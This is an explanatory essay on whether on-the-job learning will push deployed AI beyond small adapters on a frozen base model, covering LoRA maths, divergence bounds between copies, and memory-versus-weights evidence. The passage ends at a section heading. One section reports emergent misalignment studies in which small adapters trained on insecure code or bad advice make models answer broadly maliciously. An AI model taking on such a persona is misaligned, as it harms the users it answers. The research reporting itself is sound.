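# Will On-the-Job Learning Push Deployed AI Beyond Small Adapters on a Frozen Base Model?

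## Frozen models, adapters and the demand for learning on the job

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without serious loss of earlier abilities. People do this in every job they hold, but the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do not. Since 2025, researchers and company heads have argued in public about how much this matters and how hard it would be to change. How models learn on the job also affects how alike their running copies remain. At present, thousands of copies can run on the same network, with whatever a copy has learned kept in written notes or in a small add-on called an adapter. If learning on the job takes more than notes and adapters, the copies may start to differ more deeply, or the network they share may change every few weeks.

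### Weights, and why developers freeze them

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on billions of stored numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the output becomes useful. The developer stops training before release. The large trained network from which all copies start is the base model, and it is frozen when its weights stay the same during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's survey of the subject, explains that telling a chatbot it did well changes none of its weights. The model's apparent memory of a user is text in a separate database, which the software adds to the model's input when it seems relevant.

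Developers freeze models partly because of forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability through later training. New training adjusts the same numbers that hold the old abilities, so a network that trains only on new material can lose earlier ones abruptly. Developers avoid this by mixing old data in with the new, which is slow and expensive. Letting customers do the training would also be risky. Transformer points out that people with bad intentions could easily teach a live model to be racist. Developers also want to know what they have released. The conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model. A safety test from March is weaker evidence about how a model behaves in June if the model has kept changing since the test.

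This was still the normal arrangement in late 2026. On 27 October, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method for moving what a model learns during use into its long-term weights in scheduled offline phases. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* presented it as a way to end the fixed knowledge cutoff of Google's models, if the company ever shipped it.

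### Four places to put a lesson

A frozen model can still get better at a job, because an agent (a model that software allows to act, for instance by running commands or editing files) can store what it learns outside the base weights. The most immediate place is the context, all the text available to the model as it works. For example, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) co-wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad until he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. Its suggestions then became good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

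External memory consists of notes, documents, skill files and past records that outlast the session and that the model reads back later. The data company Snowflake published an example in October 2026, *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*. A sales agent counted 11,450 orders for 2025 when the right figure was 10,891, because it had included test orders. A user complained, a language model drafted a note on what might have gone wrong, and a human who knew the data approved a one-line rule to leave out orders from the internal channel. Later a different user asked about the first half of 2026. The agent gave the correct figure of 5,451 with the rule in its memory, and 5,734 without it. This is a vendor's demonstration on synthetic data, so it is little evidence of how often the method works in practice. But it does show how the method works, and that it suits lessons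 somebody can state in a sentence.

An agent can also store what it learns in weights. One way is to train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen base model and stored separately from it. A more drastic option is a full-weight update, which is further training that may change every weight of the model.

### LoRA on a single matrix

The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The weights of a language model sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix W with

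W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scale. Training changes only B and A.

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in a mid-sized model, holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. If the thin dimension is 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 × 4,096 table of changes, so the adapter can change every entry of W, but not independently of the others.

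W transforms an input of 4,096 numbers as before. Alongside it, A reduces the same input to 16 numbers and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, which the model adds to W's result. Everything the adapter contributes passes through those 16 numbers, so it can change the weight matrix in at most 16 independent directions. This limit is called the adapter's rank. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

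An adapter's size depends on its rank, which is chosen by whoever trains it. At rank 256 the adapter for this matrix would hold 12.5% as many numbers as the matrix, and at rank 2,048 it would hold exactly as many, which defeats the purpose. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines that tried ranks from 1 to 512, reports sizes for adapters on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. A rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters and a rank-256 adapter about 700 million. Rank 16 works out at roughly 44 million, which take up under 90 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the base model.

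The practical appeal of adapters is that one server can keep a single copy of W in memory along with many customers' adapters and answer all their requests in the same batch. Merging an adapter permanently adds γBA to W, so the change is no longer separate. The merged matrix is the same size as the old one and runs just as fast, but each model copy that merges what it has learned needs its own W instead of sharing one. A developer can also train a new adapter on the merged matrix and repeat the process.

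Two kinds of training can produce these changes, whether in an adapter or in all the weights. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model worked examples and makes it more likely to produce them, word by word. Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score carries far less information than a worked example, which carries some in every word, so the two methods can require quite different amounts of adapter capacity.

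### Who is asking for more

Much of the recent debate goes back to Patel's essay of June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools to clean up transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and he rated the results five out of ten. The score bothered him less than the lack of improvement. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience responded to and adjusting, but he could find no way to give a model that kind of feedback with lasting effect. He called this a "huge huge problem".

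Patel's illustration is a saxophone lesson. A pupil tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody could learn the saxophone this way, however carefully the notes were refined. Patel thought written summaries of experience would fail in the same way in most work outside software, and he had seen them fail even in software. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the session summary had left out the reason for it. He was also unimpressed by reinforcement learning as it stood, because someone would have to build a practice environment for each subtask of editing, which a human editor doesn't need.

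From this he predicted that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected such an AI to have sudden effects, because copies of a model, unlike people, could pool what each had learned.

The replies to the essay already contained most of the later disagreement. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the gap was one of degree. In his view, models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but were improving at both. He guessed that plain fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. A co-writer of the forecast scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds on flexible learning by the end of 2028, reasoning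 that AI would by then be speeding up AI research. In the scenario itself, a cruder method arrives first, with a company adding another round of fine-tuning to its model every week and eventually every day.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel, telling him in November 2025 that the emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He argued that a human being is not a general intelligence in the field's usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. The superintelligence he would build resembles a very gifted and eager 15-year-old who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

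Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less worried when he answered Patel's complaint on the Big Technology Podcast (July 2025). He said that even if the problem were never solved, ten million Nobel-level biologists who could not absorb a new textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He then suggested that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems" and would be solved by scale plus a slightly different way of thinking. His list of likely ingredients included both very long contexts and methods that update the weights, so he was not defending frozen weights.

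When Patel raised the video editor example with Amodei in person, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei relied more on context in his answer. He said the model would look through the channel's old interviews and edit history, question the staff, and do the job. He reported that engineers at Anthropic seldom complained that Claude lacked a year's experience at the company, because it could read the whole codebase. Patel objected that a codebase holds nearly everything a newcomer needs, and that few other jobs have such a written record. This seems to be a dispute about facts rather than definitions, and neither man had data on it. Amodei conceded that learning in context is somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than the learning people do at work. He still thought it might be enough when combined with broad prior training, and he also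 saw a good chance that continual learning proper would be solved within a year or two.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest prediction. In the No Priors podcast's round of forecasts in December 2025, he said that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 (gu-log, *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, 2026). "Satisfying" is open to interpretation, but by Patel's standard this had not happened by the last week of November 2026.

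In *Thoughts on AI progress*, of December 2025, Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and expected the human-level version to take another five to ten years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, he said he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind because of the speed of progress in mathematics and other fields where a machine can check the answer. He thinks AI research is similar enough that AI will soon automate it, and that this will supply whatever current models lack. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems,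 he said, but "it can't be my video editor". He therefore still sees the same shortcoming but expects it to be fixed sooner, which puts him close to the *AI 2027* writer who disagreed with him in 2025.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from it. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed hold nearly the opposite view, arguing in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's picture of it needs constant updating. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram say the bottleneck is understanding new and changing contexts, and they advertise models that are "always training".

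### The argument for leaving small adapters

In these statements, Patel, Sutskever, Amodei and Douglas disagree about when learning on the job will arrive and how much it is needed. They don't say how large a change to the weights it would require, and the future of the shared frozen base depends on that. The argument below, that the base will not survive in its present form, uses two terms. A "skill" is an ability that improves with practice and that its owner may be unable to write down. The "divergence bound" is the limit on how much the weights of two copies can differ when they share a frozen base and each has only a small adapter.

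1. Valuable agents must learn skills in use. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* supplies the usual ground for this: most jobs depend on skills specific to a company and a context, so a laboratory cannot train them all in beforehand.
2. External memory cannot carry all such skills, even with a very long context to read it into. This is the lesson of the saxophone.
3. Small adapters cannot carry the rest. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and remarks that it would take an unwieldy number of them to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.
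4. The gain from larger updates exceeds their cost. Larger updates include merged or growing adapters, full-weight updates and repeated retraining of the base. The cost includes computing power, separate storage and serving, forgetting, and fresh safety tests after each change.
5. So deployed systems will leave small adapters behind, and the divergence bound will weaken.

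## What a shared frozen base limits, and what it leaves open

The argument concludes that the divergence bound will weaken, but "divergence" can mean several things. It can refer to how many of a copy's weights training has changed, to the rank of the difference between two copies' weights (the number of independent directions it spans), or to the norm of that difference (its size). It can also mean that the copies give different probabilities to the next word, or that they act differently or pursue different goals. Most people mean differences in actions or goals when they ask whether copies will stay alike. A shared frozen base with small adapters firmly limits the rank, but it limits the norm only if somebody adds a cap. Neither limit gives a useful guarantee about how the copies will act.

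### The bound for two copies

Suppose two copies share the base matrix W and each has its own adapter of rank r. Write Δ₁ = γB₁A₁ for the change the first adapter makes and Δ₂ = γB₂A₂ for the second. The copies then use the matrices W + Δ₁ and W + Δ₂, and subtracting one from the other removes W:

(W + Δ₁) − (W + Δ₂) = Δ₁ − Δ₂

The base contributes nothing to the difference between the copies, however large it is. Each adapter changes the matrix in at most r independent directions, and two sets of r directions make at most 2r together, so

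rank(Δ₁ − Δ₂) ≤ 2r

The same result follows from the shapes of the matrices. Placing B₁ and −B₂ side by side gives a matrix with 2r columns, and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ gives one with 2r rows. The product of these two matrices, times γ, is Δ₁ − Δ₂. A product's rank cannot exceed the number of columns in its first factor, so the rank of Δ₁ − Δ₂ is at most 2r.

If two copies of a model each have a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, their versions of that matrix differ in at most 32 of 4,096 directions. Both versions therefore compute exactly the same result for at least 4,064 linearly independent inputs. The copies can still behave differently, because a real input usually has some component in the remaining 32 directions. The bound also applies to each matrix separately, and a language model passes its input through hundreds of them. Once an early matrix gives the two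 copies different results, the later matrices receive different inputs.

The bound also applies only to pairs of copies. If 256 copies each have their own rank-16 adapter, their changes can together cover all 4,096 directions (256 × 16), even though any two copies differ in at most 32.

In practice the difference may be narrower still. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters on two versions of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, with ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layer. They measured the stable rank of each adapter's change to the weights, which is the sum of the change's squared entries divided by the square of the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Stable rank is low when one or two directions dominate. It rose much more slowly than the rank they had set, so 2r is a generous limit, at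 least for these models.

### Size needs its own cap

The norm of the difference obeys an equally simple rule, the triangle inequality:

‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖ ≤ ‖Δ₁‖ + ‖Δ₂‖

The two sides are equal when the adapters point in exactly opposite directions. If each adapter has a norm of at most c, the copies are at most 2c apart. This holds for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and for the spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch a unit vector.

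But ordinary LoRA does not set a value for c. Multiplying every number in B by 1,000 makes the norm 1,000 times larger without changing the rank. Most adapters stay small because developers habitually use short training runs and cautious settings. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) introduces an adapter that limits rank and norm separately. The developer picks a maximum stretch, and a fixed transformation of A and B keeps every independent direction of the change below it. The adapter can still represent any change within the two limits. On maths and coding tasks with Llama and Mistral models, it generally matched or beat other LoRA methods and tolerated a wider range of training settings. A norm cap therefore seems practical, but developers have to choose to add one.

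A developer could also cap the norm without an adapter, by keeping a full-weight update within some distance of the base. Two copies with entirely separate weights could then both satisfy the bound on size while differing in every direction. Giving up small adapters therefore need not remove every bound.

The number of weights that training touches is a much poorer guide than either rank or norm. Even a small LoRA adapter alters every entry of its matrix and usually does no harm, while an edit to a single weight can wreck a model. Earlier work had identified single weights that cause extreme spikes in a model's internal signals. When Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set one such weight to zero in Mistral-7B, its score on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is about what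 guessing would give. Two zeroed weights took OLMo-1B from 60.6% to 27.0%. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights instead, and nothing happened. The largest weight in one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was 1.20, against 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so the harmless edit was also the bigger one. (Those five models may still have critical weights somewhere else.)

Training very few numbers can also improve a model. *TinyLoRA* adapters use fixed random patterns to spread a handful of trained numbers across whole matrices. According to *BoostLoRA* (2026), a TinyLoRA adapter with 16 trained numbers raised Qwen2.5-3B from 76% to 81% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored close to 82% with a single trained number. The number of trained values limits how much information an adapter can store, but not how far it can change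 the model's behaviour.

### From weights to outputs

For a single matrix, a small change in weights does guarantee a small change in output. *FragileFlow* (2026) uses the standard inequality, in which h is the input:

‖(W + Δ)h − Wh‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ ‖h‖

Here, the norm of Δ is the spectral norm. If two adapters each have norm 0.1 and both copies receive the same input vector of length 10, their outputs differ by at most (0.1 + 0.1) × 10 = 2.

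The difficulty is that later layers can magnify that difference. A guarantee for the whole model has to allow for the greatest magnification possible at each later layer, and these multiply. Ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, have parts with no overall limit on magnification. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the design and constrained the weights throughout training so that a limit could be proved. With 145 million weights and a limit below 10, their model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything.

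In practice, that model was far from the worst case. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens (word fragments), its largest internal signal was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. So it's quite possible that a small adapter usually produces a small change in output, but the adapter's norm doesn't prove this. *FragileFlow* also describes a more local approach, which measures how sensitive the output is to the weights at one input. That gives a tighter limit for small changes near that input, but an agent at work will keep meeting inputs nobody has measured.

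The alternative is to compare outputs directly, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one copy gives a possible next word the probability p and the other gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next words, averaged over a collection of texts. It is zero when the copies agree completely. The result depends on the texts, so two copies can look almost identical on everyday questions and still disagree badly about a topic the collection leaves out.

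Research on forgetting suggests that this measure tracks what matters better than any measure of weights does, though how much better is unclear. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared possible predictors of how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. KL divergence from the original model on the new task scored 0.96 out of 1, while measures of the size of the weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58. Much of that evidence came from a simple network and artificial tasks, and checks on language models have given weaker and more mixed results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and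 task. All three papers compare a model with its own starting point, so they apply to two diverging copies only by analogy.

### Identical weights and different memories

Two copies with no adapters have a weight difference of zero, but they can still act differently. Snowflake's sales agent, for instance, counted orders differently with and without one rule in its memory. The KL divergence between two such copies is also zero if both receive exactly the same text. In use, each copy's input includes its own notes as well as the user's question, so the same question can get different answers.

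Differences in goals are harder to measure than differences in actions, because researchers have to infer goals and have no accepted unit for the distance between two of them. Two copies with the same goal might act differently because their notes describe different circumstances, and two with different goals might act alike in every test anyone has run.

This doesn't make notes and adapters interchangeable. In *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026), the company Mind Lab simulated a social network with 128, 256 and 512 users. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, means training small add-ons such as LoRA.) In one condition, each user had a rank-4 adapter trained on 80 of a real person's old tweets. In the other, every user ran on the same unmodified Qwen3-4B model. Both conditions used the same decision prompt, network of followers and recommendation system. Opinions among users on the supportive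 side of the debate varied more than twice as much with adapters as without. The users without adapters wrote no original posts and very few comments.

So weight differences well within a small rank bound were enough to turn a rather uniform crowd into a varied one. Mind Lab ran each condition once, on one online community, and the control users had no adapters. The experiment doesn't show how varied those users would have been if given the same 80 tweets as written notes, a comparison that would be more useful for deciding whether weights matter.

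### A rank-1 adapter can change conduct broadly

The clearest evidence that low rank doesn't confine behaviour comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data comes to misbehave broadly. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues rebuilt a very small version of the set-up from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025). They froze Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, with the scale γ set to 256. They then sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score the answers for alignment and coherence. Misaligned answers rose sharply. A copy of the model with this adapter would differ from a copy without it by a matrix of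 rank 1, the lowest rank any difference can have. A rank-1 difference can still be large in magnitude, and the scale here was large.

Rao and colleagues also found that the effect was brittle. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model, and further training on bad answers no longer made it misbehave. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the same training could make the corrected model misbehave again. They also failed to reproduce the sudden internal shift that the 2025 work had linked to the onset of misbehaviour. So a rank-1 adapter can change a model's behaviour broadly, but how stable the new behaviour is depends on superficial features of the data.

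Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the rank while keeping the training data fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and collected 800 answers per rank to open questions unrelated to code. One might expect a larger adapter to do more harm, but the opposite happened:

| Training | Broadly misaligned answers |
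|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | about 0.3% |

The exact figures vary between runs (rank 32 gave 3.4% in the paper's main comparison), but the contrast between low-rank and full training held up over four repetitions. Full training produced far less misbehaviour than the rank-1 adapter even though it moved the model's internal signals about 1.75 times as far from their starting point, so the size of the change doesn't explain the contrast. Drake and Eberstadt also penalised full training for moving the weights away from the base. Strong penalties cut the insecure coding itself from 9.9% to zero, while broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or less throughout.

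Their explanation is that the base model already contains an internal direction associated with malicious characters. Turning that direction up makes insecure code somewhat more likely and takes very little capacity, so training a small adapter tends to produce this change. The malice then shows up everywhere else. Full training has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate habit. As evidence, they extracted the direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its original pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% when they added random directions. If this is right, a small adapter can have large effects by amplifying what is already in the base, and each copy that shares the base could take on any of the characters it contains.

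This evidence doesn't support larger updates in general. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on openly bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were broadly misaligned. With insecure code, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The prompt format also mattered, as one set of adapted weights gave 4.8% misaligned answers with plain text and 2.1% in the model's usual chat format. These results support only the limited conclusion that the rank or norm of a weight change is not enough to tell how broadly a model's conduct has changed.

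### What 198 adapters from one base show

Differences between small adapters can also be useful. Mind Lab used reinforcement learning to train about 200 adapters on a single Qwen3-30B base, all with the same maths problems. The training runs differed only in the order of the data and in which parts of it were masked. Mind Lab then took a majority vote among the answers of k adapters on AIME24, the 2024 papers of an American mathematics competition.

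A single adapter scored 36.44% on average. Ten scored 42.67%, a hundred 46.33%, and 198 reached 48.67%. As a control, Mind Lab took repeated samples from one model and let those vote. This peaked at 43.78% with 24 samples and then stopped improving. Over the range tested, the score from different adapters roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.386 + 0.0172 ln(k)

so each doubling of the number of adapters added a little over one percentage point.

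Voting helps only when the voters make different mistakes. If 198 adapters all failed the same problems with the same wrong answers, the vote would score no better than one of them. The vote among adapters kept improving after the vote among samples had stalled, so the adapters' answers seem to differ in ways that random sampling from one model doesn't reproduce. Agents in 198 different jobs would have far more reason to differ than these adapters did.

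The evidence is weaker than the two-decimal scores suggest. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the gap between 48.67% and 43.78% is about one and a half problems. Mind Lab averaged over 30 random selections of adapters, but any two selections of 198 from a pool of 200 share almost all their adapters.

Selecting and voting among varied outputs can also produce gains of this kind, even if small weight changes don't reach different skills. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that specialist models lie close to large pretrained models in weight space. Adding random noise to the weights, keeping the variants that did best and letting them vote was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) left the weights frozen and instead added a random bias to the model's output scores. With the same selection and voting,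 this did as well or better on most reasoning tasks.

The criticism only partly applies to Mind Lab, which trained its adapters and didn't select the best ones. But repeated sampling is a weaker control than the one Dufour and colleagues used, and random output biases might have closed some of the remaining gap. The experiment is decent evidence that copies within a small rank bound can give usefully different answers, but weak evidence that they have different skills, and it doesn't test whether they have different goals.

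### Copies now and versions over time

The comparison so far has been between two copies running at the same moment, but the model a company serves in June can also be compared with the one it served in March. Divergence between copies and drift between versions are easy to confuse because both are differences between two sets of weights, but one can grow while the other shrinks. If a company retrains all the weights every week and sends the result to every server, its copies are identical on any given day, while the model may drift a long way over a year. The weekly fine-tuning in the *AI 2027* scenario works this way.

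The table gives the bounds for one weight matrix under six arrangements. T is the number of merged adapters, and "capped" means the developer limits the norm.

| Arrangement | Two copies running now | One copy now and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | Weights identical | Weights identical |
| Separate adapter per copy | Rank at most 2r; size bounded if capped | Same bounds, while the base stays |
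| Merged adapters per copy | Rank at most 2rT after T merges in each copy, up to full rank; with a cap on each adapter, the size limit grows with T | Rank at most rT for T merges since the earlier version, up to full rank; size limit grows likewise |
| Full weights per copy | No useful rank bound; size bounded if the distance from the base is capped | Same as between copies |
| Shared full-weight updates | Weights identical | No useful rank bound; size bounded if the distance from the base is capped |
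| Periodic replacement of the base | Rank at most 2r for separate adapters on the same base; no bound across different bases | No bound across a replacement |

An unmerged adapter limits a copy's drift over time as well as its divergence from other copies. However long a copy trains the same adapter, its weights today and its weights a year ago are both within rank r of the same base, so they differ by rank 2r at most. Merging adapters into the base removes this limit. *BoostLoRA* gives the maximum rank of T successive rank-r changes as rT, or the smaller dimension of the matrix if that is lower. For two copies that merge separately, the limits add. With rank-16 adapters and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the difference between the copies could reach full rank after 128 merges in each, because 2 × 16 × 128 = 4,096. That would take about four months of nightly merges or two and a half years of weekly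 merges at the earliest, since successive adapters may reuse the same directions. Only merges made after the copies separate count, so a company that merges the same adapters into every copy keeps them identical.

Full-weight updates have no rank bound, and *RL's Razor* found that the changes made by the different training methods it checked all had full rank. Replacing the base can also make it impossible to compare weights directly. If the new model has layers of a different size, its weights can't be subtracted from the old ones, which leaves only outputs or conduct to compare. The same applies to copies running side by side during a changeover, when some use the old base and some use the new one.

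The table also shows a gap in the argument's last step, because deployed systems could move beyond small adapters without their copies growing apart. If a developer pools what all the copies have learned and trains it into one shared set of weights, the copies become more alike than they were with separate adapters, and the change appears as drift between versions instead. Larger updates make copies grow apart only if what each copy learns is not shared with the others.

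## Whether skills learned at work need weight changes

If agents could keep everything they learn at work in writing, nobody would have to choose between small adapters and larger updates. The argument's second premise is that external memory cannot hold all the skills a valuable agent must learn. Patel's saxophone lesson makes this plausible, but it is only an analogy. Experiments from 2026 give the premise some support for certain skills, but they also suggest that many apparent limits of memory come from bad note-taking.

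A written lesson can fail because the agent never worked the lesson out, recorded it badly, or can't do what a good note describes even after reading it. A developer can address bad note-taking by training the shared base model to take better notes, which keeps all copies of the model identical. An agent needs to learn through its weights only if nobody can put the lesson into words, or if reading the words isn't enough.

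### The case for text

In *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, argues for storing what an agent learns as text. People can read the agent's notes to check whether a lesson is right, whereas finding a bad lesson in the weights takes systematic testing. They can correct a note by editing or deleting a line, and if an update makes the agent worse, the developer can restore an earlier version. Letta adds that models are too large for anyone to store a full set of weights after every lesson. That is a good objection to full-weight updates but a weak one to adapters, which can take up less than 100 megabytes.

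A company can also reuse its notes when it switches to a new base model, but it loses whatever it trained into the old weights. This matters a good deal when developers release a better base model every few months. And a note can preserve more of the feedback than a score can, as Snowflake's one-line rule about test orders did.

Some researchers prefer text because they distrust weight updates. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026), in *Panini*, propose a structured text memory because, they argue, a trained model's weights entangle knowledge with skills, which makes updating them delicate. Kang (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, argues that a model can learn a series of tasks from its context alone and forget less than it would through weight updates. The essay *When Memories Get Good* claims that context plus memory can replace weight updates for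 most practical purposes. It argues that training a model on a day's work now usually causes severe forgetting or produces only a tiny update, because a day yields so little useful data. Another essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, makes a similar point by comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

### What memory products do

Products have mostly taken this route. By June 2026, according to Letta's *Towards Agents That Learn*, memory management, skill files and "dreaming" (processing memories between sessions) had become central features of coding agents such as Claude Code and general agents such as OpenClaw. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a more modest consumer version, a personal agent that acts on details its user has mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions when it sends dinner invitations. In October, Meta announced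 Active Memory for its Muse Wonder models. The feature carries what matters to a user between conversations and recalls what is relevant to the task, but the announcement doesn't explain how it works.

A friend's nut allergy is about the easiest thing for an agent to learn, since it fits in a few words and needs no practice. Work conventions are harder, but they also seem to suit text. Engineering teams at Salesforce put naming conventions, workflow patterns and other team knowledge into skill files for Claude Code. The company reports that its curated skills made the agent more accurate and reliable on Salesforce-specific coding tasks in an internal benchmark, and cut unnecessary cost. But an institution with many engineers maintains those files, and an agent left to write its own notes may do much worse.

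### Where text runs short

Letta concedes several of the objections. At the end of 2025 the leading models could read between 200,000 and a million tokens at once, but their reasoning got worse well before they reached the limit. An agent that keeps raw logs has to process them again every time it uses them. With 100,000 tokens of notes and 1,000 requests a day, it would reread 100 million tokens daily, although caching avoids much of that computation. An agent that summarises its logs instead can lose an important detail without warning, as happened when Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation. Entries also go out of date and contradict each other. Letta expects agents eventually to move some of their notes into weights, mainly to save computing power.

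A deeper objection concerns lessons that depend on one another. A model can easily apply a dozen separate rules. Applying several hundred lessons is much harder when each holds only under certain conditions and many build on others, because the model must work out every time which ones matter and how they combine. A practised person does this by habit, which leaves attention free for learning things that build on those lessons. Unlike rereading the lessons, training might give a model similar habits.

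Some indirect evidence suggests that models struggle with connected material. In the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), an engineer gave coding agents real bug reports from Kubernetes, a program with millions of lines of code. The agents often found the right files but then failed to connect the changes across them or misjudged how far the problem extended. None of the agents had been trained on the Kubernetes code, so the experiment shows a weakness in using retrieved text but not that changing the weights would fix it.

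### Eight ways of learning, one small model

The most direct comparison of text with weights is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley, the investment firm Capital Fund Management and elsewhere. Its main experiments start from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model goes through a series of stages and learns from each using one of eight methods.

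| Method | How it learns | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the prompt repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring versions | Text only |
| ACE | Adds to and edits a written playbook | Text only |
| SFT | Trains on correct answers | All weights |
| SDFT | Trains on the new task while staying close to the outputs of its own previous version | All weights |
| GRPO | Makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely | All weights |
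| SDPO | Learns to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones | All weights |
| Cartridges | Compresses long texts into a small trained add-on | Add-on only; base frozen |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights temporarily as it reads each input | A few layers |

After every stage the researchers test the model on all the tasks, including those it has not reached yet. This produces what they call a forgetting matrix. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after stage i, and row 0 holds the scores from before any learning. With K tasks, two averages summarise the matrix:

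backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k from 2 to K

Backward transfer is the average change in a model's scores on earlier tasks, from just after it learned each one to the end of the series. Suppose a model learns three tasks in turn, and by the end its accuracy has fallen from 60% to 50% on the first and from 70% to 40% on the second. Its backward transfer is −20 points, the average of −10 and −30. Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks helped with a later one before the model had trained on it. An agent that only memorises its latest task can do well at each stage and still have a forward transfer of zero. The study reports learning curves and individual scores but gives no table of average backward or forward transfer.

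### Three unrelated tasks in a row

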